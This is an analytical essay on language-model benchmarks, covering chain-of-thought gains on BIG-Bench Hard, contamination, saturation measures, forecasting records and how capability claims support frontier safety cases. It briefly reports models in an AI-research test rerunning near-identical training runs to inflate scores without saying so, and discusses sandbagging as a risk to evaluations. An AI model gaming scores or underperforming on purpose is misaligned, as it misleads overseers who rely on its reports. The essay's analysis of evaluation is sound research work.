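A large group of researchers built BIG-Bench (2022), a collection of more than 200 language tasks, and recorded how well human raters did on them. According to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023), the best models soon beat the average rater on 65% of the tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that Suzgun and colleagues then dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores or no simple way of marking answers, along with every task on which the best reported model beat the average rater. The remaining 23 tasks became BIG-Bench Hard.

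Suzgun and colleagues chose these 23 tasks to find out whether chain of thought would help. They didn't claim that language models can't do the tasks, though a reader could easily have taken the set that way. Li, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Chain of Code*, later ran the same comparison on two other models, giving each model three solved examples of the task in the prompt. Human raters averaged 68%.

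| Prompt | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | PaLM 2-S* (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 55% | 49% |
| Chain of thought | 72% | 61% |
| Chain of Code | 84% | 78% |

With chain of thought, OpenAI's model went from 13 points below the average rater to 4 points above, without further training. Researchers had described chain of thought in January 2022, months before the 23 tasks were selected, so a model needed no new idea to match the average rater on them.

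*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the technique, suggests that it helps most when a task takes several steps, the model is large and the scaling curve is fairly flat. Benchmark authors have used flat curves as evidence that a task is out of reach for larger models. If the suggestion is right, a flat curve from direct answers is also a sign that testers should try another prompt.

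Chain of Code, the third prompt, has the model write a program. Python runs the lines it can, and the model guesses the result of the lines it can't, such as a check for whether a sentence is sarcastic. In an ablation, the score was 48% with Python alone and at most 63% with the model simulating every line, compared with 84% for the two together.

When Li and colleagues prompted text-davinci-003 with solved examples from other tasks, it scored 50% with direct answers, 55% with chain of thought and 61% with Chain of Code, all below the human average. The model therefore beat that average only when the prompt included solved examples of the same type of problem. Chain of thought also helped only the largest of the four OpenAI models they tested, so the improvement depended partly on model size.

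Schaeffer and colleagues rewrote the solved examples so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers stayed correct. In one, a step relies on the claim that English does not permit multiple negatives. OpenAI's Codex did almost as well with these examples as with valid ones, and better than when it answered directly. They also found logical errors in the original prompts for at least three tasks. The model evidently did not learn valid reasoning from the examples. More likely, the examples prompted it to write out steps it could already produce, in which case the direct-answer scores had understated its ability. Schaeffer and colleagues are more cautious and doubt that the gains show logical reasoning at all.

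### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

By 2025 the best models had nearly perfect scores on many of the 23 tasks. BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces each task with a harder one that tests a similar skill, such as following many linked deductions or learning a new rule from examples. At its launch, the best ordinary model scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model scored 44.8%. The highest score on LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard is now 74.4%, for Google's Gemma 4 31B, but the leaderboard lists only nine models.

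The rise from 44.8% to 74.4% may be smaller than it looks. The launch scores are harmonic means across tasks, and LLM Stats doesn't specify which kind of average it uses. One very low score can pull a harmonic mean down sharply. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid* (2026), Llama-3.3 70B gets 20.3% of the problems right, but its harmonic mean is 8.7%.

The same study shows how a harness can hide a difference between models. GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, scored 19.1%, about the same as Llama. But the harness could not extract an answer from 58.3% of its responses, compared with 4.3% of Llama's. Among responses with a readable answer, GPT-OSS was right about 46% of the time and Llama about 21%. The unreadable responses may have been to harder problems, so 46% probably overstates the model's accuracy, but 19.1% is a poor measure of what it can do.

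### Algorithms, data and computing power

For most benchmarks, nobody ran comparisons this careful, so researchers estimate how much each factor contributed from many models at once. They usually measure software progress, which is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If software progress is 3× a year, a developer can get the same result a year later with a third of the compute. "Software" includes training data as well as algorithms.

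Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a single capability $C$ and each benchmark a single difficulty, and that the difference between them determines the score. They then relate capability to training compute $F$:

$$C = k\ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ is the benefit from more compute and $b$ is the quality of the software. They estimated $k$ as 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

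Their results also suggest that software accounts for a little over half of the yearly rise in the best models' capability, which was 0.55 units. But their range for software's contribution, 0.1 to 0.5 units, allows a share anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths. Much of the uncertainty comes from $k$. Estimating it from the second Llama generation alone gives 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 gives 20×.

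Other estimates differ even more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the models that use the least compute reach a level that others have already reached. In the post's LessWrong discussion, a reader objects that developers tune later models to benchmarks and that test items leak over time, and the author accepts both limitations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author's best guess is 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

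Several estimates may agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three estimates near 3× or 4× a year measure different things. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the third concerns the cost of running one.

Even an accurate rate would not show how many new ideas there were. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular improvements. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Combined, the improvements reduced compute by 7.9×, less than the 21.7× obtained by multiplying their individual gains.

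The large gains depended on scale. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023. They attribute 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text.

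This matters for the verdicts because the Transformer dates from 2017, so for a benchmark from 2019, much of what later looks like algorithmic progress may be the growing benefit of an idea already published. The main objection is that the largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the result depends on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

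Training data may matter more than either. Beren Millidge argued this from the history of the field in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's site, tested it by training small models with different combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

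The two factors overlap heavily here too. Multiplying them gives 44, but changing both together gives a gain of 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. The experimenters warn that small models are especially sensitive to data quality, and that better recipes also made it possible to train large models at all, which this measure doesn't capture. Still, if the result holds at larger scales, it counts against many claims that a task needs new ideas, under a rule that doesn't count new data as a new idea.

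Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought is the best candidate for an important new idea. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 10× more pretraining compute to match the scores on GPQA, MATH and a practice version of the AIME of the reasoning models built from it with this method. A comparison of two Claude models suggested that about half the gain came from the training and half from the longer thinking.

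Ten times the compute is expensive but feasible, so these tests might have been solved without the new method, only a few years later. This estimate is rough because it comes from a curve through a few GPT models that differed in more than compute. The curve probably overestimates the effect of compute and so underestimates the new method's contribution.

### Contamination as a rival explanation

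Perhaps some benchmarks were never solved in the sense their authors meant, because the models had seen the questions. Researchers can test this by rewriting the questions or by writing new ones of equal difficulty. Suppose a model has memorised a fraction $m$ of the items and would get a fraction $a$ right by ability alone. It scores $a$ on the new items and $a + m(1-a)$ on the originals, so the gap is

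$$m(1-a).$$

A model that has memorised 30% of the items and can solve 40% of the others scores 58% on the originals, 18 points more than it would without memorisation. If it can solve 90% of the others, the gap is only 3 points. The test therefore becomes less sensitive as models improve, but contamination also inflates their scores less.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, including GPQA and MMLU. They asked each question in 24 ways, changing the wording, the solved examples, the randomness of the output or stray characters in the prompt. Models that did well on a dataset also answered its questions consistently, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Few models did unusually well on the original wording, which the researchers take as a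 sign of little contamination.

This is evidence that the models weren't relying on rote memory of exact wording. It is weaker evidence that the answers hadn't leaked, since a model that has learned an answer may recognise a lightly reworded question. The study also left out closed models, which hold most of the top scores. The VeRA study's comparison on GPQA Diamond supports the same conclusion, with similar limits.

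Heavier rewriting can make questions harder, so a lower score is difficult to interpret. *PAL* (2022) reports that a model using chain of thought scored 65.6% on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, but only 23.3% when the questions had larger numbers. Memorised answers could explain the fall, but so could the harder arithmetic, since a person without a calculator would also make more mistakes. Giving the model solved examples with larger numbers raised its score only to 23.8%.

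Fresh problems give the strongest evidence against contamination. The olympiad problems were new when models attempted them, and the best ARC-AGI-3 scores come from hidden games. Contamination is a more plausible explanation for GPT-3's score on the Winograd schemas, which were already online. Practice on similar puzzles is the more likely problem with ARC-AGI-2. Rewording the puzzles can't detect this practice, because it would help with the reworded versions too.

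### How general the new methods were

New methods contributed to most of these solutions, and most of those methods were general. The same kind of reasoning training raised scores on MATH, PlanBench, GPQA and ARC-AGI-1. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across its collection of benchmarks and found essentially no improvement on only about 10% of the benchmarks. The gains were larger in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. Benchmarks tend to use checkable answers, so reasoning training is probably less general than these results suggest.

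Several of the new methods also arrived soon. BERT appeared seven months after the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, and majority voting about a year after MATH. But BERT came six years after the Winograd schemas, and o1 almost five years after ARC-AGI-1, so those two claims were right if they meant that existing methods would fail for several years.

Researchers built some methods for specific benchmarks, such as the fine-tuned systems for the Winograd schemas and the contest entries for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. General models later came close to the fine-tuned systems' best score and overtook the contest entries of 2024 and 2025. But if developers also trained the general models on similar puzzles, those models differ less from the specialised methods than they appear to.

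On SuperGLUE, LAMBADA and BIG-Bench Hard, new methods mattered little.

In reinforcement learning, the contributions of new ideas and scale are hard to separate. Millidge credits its recent success partly to algorithmic breakthroughs, but also to pretrained models becoming good enough to solve some problems by themselves. A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. A researcher who tried reinforcement learning on GPT-2 would probably have rejected it, and failures on small models would have been a poor guide to which methods would work on large ones.

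## The record as a whole

Models have solved nearly every famous benchmark whose authors predicted that scaling would fail or that the task would need new ideas. These cases show how such predictions can fail, but not how often they do, because the benchmarks are not a random sample.

Some of the selection makes authors look less reliable than they are. People retell a forecast like the $10^{35}$ parameters for MATH because it failed so badly, but they have little reason to mention claims that held. They also tend to leave out unsolved benchmarks, although claims about those may still prove right. Which benchmarks are unsolved depends heavily on the date. ARC-AGI-3 was still unsolved on 1 September 2026, but GPT-6 Astra saturated it the next day, according to OpenAI.

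Another selection effect makes researchers' judgement look better than it is. When a researcher thinks of a task that seems too hard for models and a model passes it right away, the researcher usually doesn't publish it. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark "already dead" if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. Published difficulty claims are therefore nearly always true when they first appear, even if researchers' intuitions are poor.

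### Drawing a fair sample

A fair sample would start from a list that doesn't depend on how the benchmarks turned out, such as every language benchmark published at the main machine-learning conferences between 2018 and 2023. The work would then go roughly as follows:

1. Draw papers from the list at random, including papers that make no prediction.
2. Have two readers who don't know the later scores copy out each prediction and decide what would count as solving the benchmark.
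3. Run current models on every benchmark, with good prompts and harnesses. If researchers lost interest in a benchmark in 2021, its last published score is no guide to whether today's models could solve it.
4. Compare benchmarks whose authors predicted lasting difficulty with others that had similar first scores and no such prediction.

The comparison in the last step matters most for deciding whether to trust authors' predictions. If both groups last equally long, the prediction adds no information beyond the low first score.

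The sample would also have to be much larger than the collection of famous cases, which contains fewer than 15 claims. If about half of all claims are right, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 claims.

### When benchmarks stop separating models

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, sampled more systematically, though they studied how benchmarks age rather than what benchmark authors had predicted. They took candidates from widely cited papers and from 61 reports by major AI developers, requiring those from the reports to appear in at least five. They added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps, for a total of 60 text-only benchmarks between one month and nine and a half years old.

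They call a benchmark saturated when chance could explain the differences between the top models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Their index compares the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error}}.$$

An index near 1 means the benchmark no longer separates the top models. Suppose a test has 2,500 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 87%. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if the test had only $\sqrt{2500} = 50$ questions, to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. That gives a standard error of 6.4 points and an index of 0.80, above their 0.7 threshold for high saturation. Using all 2,500 questions would give a standard error of 0.9 points and an index of almost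 zero.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. That count is less trustworthy than the benchmarks' ranking, because it depends more on the adjustment for test size. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test sizes instead, the ranking stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five.

| Feature | Link with saturation | Weakness of the evidence |
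|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% saturated among those under two years old, 54.5% among those over five | Not statistically significant by itself |
| More test questions | Less saturation | The index partly builds this in |
| Expert curation | Less saturation at similar ages | Crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average |
| Hidden test questions | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 hide them |
| Free-form answers | No clear difference | |
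| Several languages | Less saturation, but mostly because of age | Averages 33 months old, against 49 for English-only tests |

Age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation when the researchers considered all the features together. But if two benchmarks have identical top scores, the one with more questions automatically gets a lower index, because its standard error is smaller. The lower index also reflects a real advantage of large tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that models master the easy questions first, after which only the hard ones can separate them, and a large test has more of those left.

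A difficulty claim depends on how long a benchmark takes to solve, which this study doesn't measure. Its index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark would look saturated if five models bunched around 10%, even though no model had come close to solving it. Conversely, the study lists BIG-Bench Hard as unsaturated, although a model had passed its average human rater by 2023.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) measured lifetimes differently, using results from Papers With Code, then the largest central collection of benchmark scores. It found that scores rose steadily on some benchmarks, such as ImageNet, and stalled for a long time on others. On a third group, scores stayed flat and then suddenly jumped, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that a benchmark will last.

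*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a reasoning benchmark as solved once a model reaches 80%. At least one family of models had solved nearly all of those released before 2025, and nearly all the unsolved ones were recent. Authors may have learned to write harder tests, but the same pattern would appear if new benchmarks were no harder than old ones and models hadn't had time to solve them.

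### Keeping unsolved benchmarks in the count

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works for benchmarks too.

In a hypothetical set of eight benchmarks, models solved four, after one, two, two and four years. Researchers have followed the four unsolved ones for 18 months, three years, three years and five years. The median lifetime of the solved benchmarks is two years, but this excludes the unsolved ones, three of which have already lasted longer.

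The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts each unsolved benchmark for as long as researchers have followed it. If $n_i$ benchmarks are unsolved and still under observation just before time $t_i$, and models solve $d_i$ of them at that time, the estimated share that lasts beyond time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

| Time | Unsolved and under observation | Solved at that time | Estimated share still unsolved |
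|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 88% |
| 2 years | 6 | 2 | 88% × 4/6 = 58% |
| 4 years | 2 | 1 | 58% × 1/2 = 29% |

The count falls from eight to six between the first two rows because models solved one benchmark and researchers had followed another for only 18 months. The estimate first drops below half at four years, which is therefore the median lifetime, twice the figure from the solved benchmarks alone. The last step is very uncertain because it uses only two benchmarks.

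The method assumes that the benchmarks still under observation are typical of those that dropped out of the count. That is doubtful for AI, where the unsolved benchmarks are mostly new and models improve faster than they used to. The lifetimes of the three ARC-AGI versions, for example, have shrunk. A curve fitted mainly to old benchmarks would overestimate how long a new one will last, so a careful analyst would fit separate curves for different periods.

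### How forecasters did on the same benchmarks

Benchmark authors rarely give a score and a date, so their predictions are hard to check. Professional forecasters give both. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had released MATH, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years, for a prize pool of $5,000 per question. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

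At the end of 2024 the newsletter AI Digest opened a similar survey, which 421 people answered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

| Forecast for | Benchmark | Best score when asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2022 | MMLU | | 57.1% | about 68% |
| End of 2025 | FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
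| End of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| End of 2025 | OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| End of 2025 | Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| End of 2025 | RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The 2021 forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% in 2025, but Minerva reached that score three years early. Even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, who thought it assumed very fast progress. This is close to a direct comparison between a benchmark author and forecasters, and the author expected even slower progress than they did. He also recalls that someone called MATH pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

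The size of the MATH error is partly due to luck. Minerva's result came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

Yet the forecasters had clearly not expected a jump like this. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty participants could express, so Steinhardt also looked at a forecast without this restriction. He had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Models' best score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

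Progress on one of the four benchmarks was somewhat slower than forecast. That benchmark tested whether image classifiers can withstand small changes designed to fool them.

By the next year, some forecasters had adjusted. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports a best MATH score of 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast he had made a year before. The same project also reached 78%, but that score did not count because its verifier used training data that the rules excluded. Steinhardt judged that he and the public forecasting site Metaculus had done best, followed by AI experts and then generalist "superforecasters" in a tournament run by Karger and colleagues, with Hypermind last.

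The tournament's superforecasters at first gave a 5% chance that MATH scores would pass 55% in 2024. The AI experts' final median forecast for that year was a score of 80%, with a 5% chance of a score above 95%. OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% that September, just inside the top of the experts' range.

Steinhardt was surprised that the experts did so well, because the ones he had talked to a year earlier had expected too little. But those were informal conversations, whereas the experts in the tournament were asked for numbers and offered a small reward for accuracy. Experts who choose to enter a tournament are also probably better at forecasting, which may have helped.

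The errors for 2025 are smaller and go in both directions. This is partly because o3 appeared around the time of the survey and raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%, so forecasters who used the new scores had less of the rise left to predict. AI Digest also recruited mainly from its own readers, who were less likely to underestimate progress because half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

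The respondents' worst miss, on Cybench, resembles the mistake that benchmark authors make. Few respondents explained their answers, but some who did pointed to how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

### Claims that have lasted, at least in part

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark on which models still fail most of the tasks. It gives AI agents 240 paid projects from the freelance platform Upwork, such as floor plans, animated adverts and jewellery designs. Human judges decide whether a client would accept each result as at least equal to a professional's. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). At launch, the best agent succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

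By June 2026 the best score was 4.17%, or ten projects. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who works on the index at Scale AI, said that agents were "still in this very low region" (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*). She advised companies to base decisions on existing proof rather than projections. By mid-July Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, according to results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

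Sehwag's description was accurate in June. Her advice was riskier than it sounds, because a company that plans around today's score is also predicting that the score will stay about the same.

Better elicitation accounts for an unknown part of the summer jump. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new set-up in which agents could operate professional software with a mouse and keyboard and work for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The Center published no score for the previous leader in this set-up, so nobody can separate the effect of the set-up exactly from that of a better model. But GPT-5.5 scored only 6.3% with the same tools, so the tools alone don't explain Fable 5's result. Fable 5 had a larger budget, however, at $150 a project against $50, because its text costs more to generate.

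The Center also found that agents succeeded about as often on projects that take people a long time as on short ones. For this kind of work, how long people need is a poor guide to which projects will stay difficult for agents.

A more recent claim concerns AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test that Epoch AI built around a training method that people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the method, were each asked to invent something as good, with 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

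GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their scores, and neither write-up made this clear. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper also fell short, which suggests that implementing a known idea was difficult too.

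This is good evidence about two models and one invention. The standard was demanding because people publish the methods that work. A typical human attempt with the same budget would probably fall short too. Owen and Bye don't predict that the result will last. They call recent progress "exceptionally fast" and plan to repeat the test.

Models can also speed up research without making discoveries on their own. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from an outside investigation that the company has already crossed that threshold.

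Models have similarly fallen short on ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best model scored 65%. None of the six newer models that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Anson Ho had earlier seen models fail at every one of his own tasks at Epoch AI, but he expected them to succeed by the end of the decade.

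### Why predictions tend to be too cautious

Selective memory can't be the only reason that so many known errors underestimate progress. Steinhardt chose his four benchmarks before anyone knew the results, and scores on three of them rose faster than forecasters expected, though four benchmarks are a small sample.

Authors also have an incentive to present their benchmarks as hard, since a test that models will soon pass attracts little interest. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* reports that Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, recommends questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. This advice and the practice of keeping items that models fail help explain why first scores are so low. The incentive doesn't explain the forecasts for MATH, because Hypermind's participants earned money for accuracy and had no benchmark to promote.

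Weak elicitation could have misled both groups, since forecasters start from the baselines that authors publish. A commenter on Steinhardt's 2022 post points out that when the contest began, the known results on MATH came from only two set-ups, neither of which used chain of thought. The commenter argues that forecasters should therefore have allowed for a much wider range of scores, and also suggests looking at how scores on other benchmarks had changed after publication. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

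Some of the error was hard to avoid, because few people in 2021 had reason to expect that Google would train a model as large as Minerva on so much mathematical text within a year. But forecasters who repeatedly underestimate progress should raise their estimates, and by 2025 they apparently had. Benchmark authors get much less feedback of this kind, because most make one prediction per benchmark and nobody scores it.

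A forecaster can also judge each method correctly and still be wrong about the benchmark. Suppose ten groups each try a different method, and each has a 10% chance of a large gain within a year. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one group succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Steinhardt noticed something like this in his own forecast for 2023. He had listed several ways MATH scores might improve and expected only some to happen, but most did.

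## How difficulty claims enter tests for dangerous abilities

AI developers also predict what their models can't do, and some of their decisions depend on those predictions being right. Before releasing a new model, the leading companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, attack computer systems or automate AI research. If the model does badly enough, the company can release it with ordinary safeguards. Underestimating models leaves a benchmark author with a test that saturates early, but it may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the protections it needs.

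### How test results lead to decisions

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared the companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and reported that most describe levels of ability that would pose a severe risk and compare test results with those levels. The policies began as voluntary commitments, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

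The consequences of a test result differ between companies:

- OpenAI defines two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a High model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.
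- Google defines "critical capability levels", each the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a foreseeable way. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires extra protections and a written safety argument for a model that reaches one.
- Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the capability thresholds but separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone.

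Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes in detail how the company tests for two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Computer-marked questions and planning tasks provide evidence about CB-1. For CB-2, specialists work with the model on dangerous scenarios and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Many of these tests use a version of the model without its usual training to refuse harmful requests.

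Testers often measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. The UK's AI institute has sorted such challenges into high-school, university and professional levels. To assess a model's ability to do AI research, Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience of using the model in daily work and on whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress.

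### The four premises of an inability argument

Engineers in other industries have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal practice to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. It stresses that engineers should maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system leaves service.

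The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches this inability argument, and Google has turned it into a rule. Google accepts the risk of a model below all the company's thresholds because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm.

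Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. In their example, a developer has to show that a model can't raise a technically minded non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose practice tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, that predict success in real attacks.
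2. Measure how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model, and set a passing score from the results.
3. Test the model in several ways, for example as an independent agent and as an assistant to people.
4. Show that the testers got the best performance they could out of the model.
5. Compare the result with the passing score, and have outsiders review it.

The conclusion that a company can safely release the model and leave it in use for some months depends on four premises. Each relies on a kind of claim that benchmark authors also make.

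| Premise | Claim that supports it |
|---|---|
| The test covers the steps that matter | Requirement claim: causing the harm requires what the test measures |
| The testers elicited the model's best performance | Difficulty claim: the task is hard for the model, not just for this set-up |
| The model failed | Difficulty claim: current systems can't do the task |
| It will keep failing until the next test | Duration claim, perhaps based on a scaling claim or a new-ideas claim |

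Benchmark authors usually claim that passing their test shows an ability. The requirement claim in the first row is the converse, that any system with the dangerous ability would pass. An inability argument needs this converse so that a failure shows the ability is missing. A test can support the usual claim but not the converse. For example, perhaps only a real virologist could pass a particular exam, yet someone could do the relevant laboratory work without knowing most of the answers.

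Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest dangerous scenarios, because a model that fails those is unlikely to be a concern in the others. This assumes that models and people find the same things easy, which is risky because models that answered nearly all the GPQA Diamond questions still did badly with an IKEA manual.

The second premise is hard to establish because attackers may work harder than testers. Google makes this point about misuse in its framework, but for AI research it doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder than it does itself. Testers can also miss simple improvements. In its running history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low, but on BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought prompting alone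 had moved a model from below the average human rater's score to above it.

Goemans and colleagues also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They thought it very unlikely in 2024 models. Fine-tuning a model on good solutions can help against both problems, but a state with a secret collection of software vulnerabilities might have better training examples than the tester.

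Even the third premise, that the model failed, doesn't show that the model can't do the task. If a model fails all 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. At a true rate of 5%, an attacker who can try 30 times has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, which may be enough for a break-in.

The template deals with the fourth premise indirectly, through monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and passing scores set low enough to leave room for improvement. A developer arguing for the premise directly must predict how soon better tools or training will make the model pass. The MATH and LAMBADA papers made such predictions, and progress was much faster than they suggested.

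Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. This can happen without bad intent too. For example, a low launch score on a filtered benchmark looks reassuring in a safety case.

### Three tests and their records

Evaluators have used the following tests for hacking, virology and AI research. The Cybench scores for 2024 and 2025 and both RE-Bench scores come from the AI Digest survey comparison.

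| Test | Human baseline | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (August 2024) | First team to solve each task took from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours | 17.5% | 35% by late 2024, 82% by the end of 2025, 100% of 35 tasks in 2026 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (2025) | Experts average 22.1% | Best model beat 94% of virologists | 58% to 59% for Anthropic's strongest models by September 2026 |
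| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | Human experts = 1 | 0.60 by late 2024 | 1.13 by the end of 2025 |

For *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) took 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions and measured each one's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it. This measure predicted the models' results well at the time. At least one model solved 73% of the tasks that had taken people up to 11 minutes, and none solved a longer one without hints. The hardest task had taken a team 136 times as long as an 11-minute task. Zhang, Perry and colleagues wrote that models seemed to struggle with "insights" that take experts time to find.

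The test conditions made this look like a firmer limit than it was. Each model had one attempt and at most 15 actions, and it could see only its instructions and its last three exchanges with the computer. An expert working on a 25-hour problem would also do badly under those conditions. The authors tried other set-ups, including web search and a more flexible terminal. The best score rose only to 20%, but these set-ups kept the limits on actions and memory.

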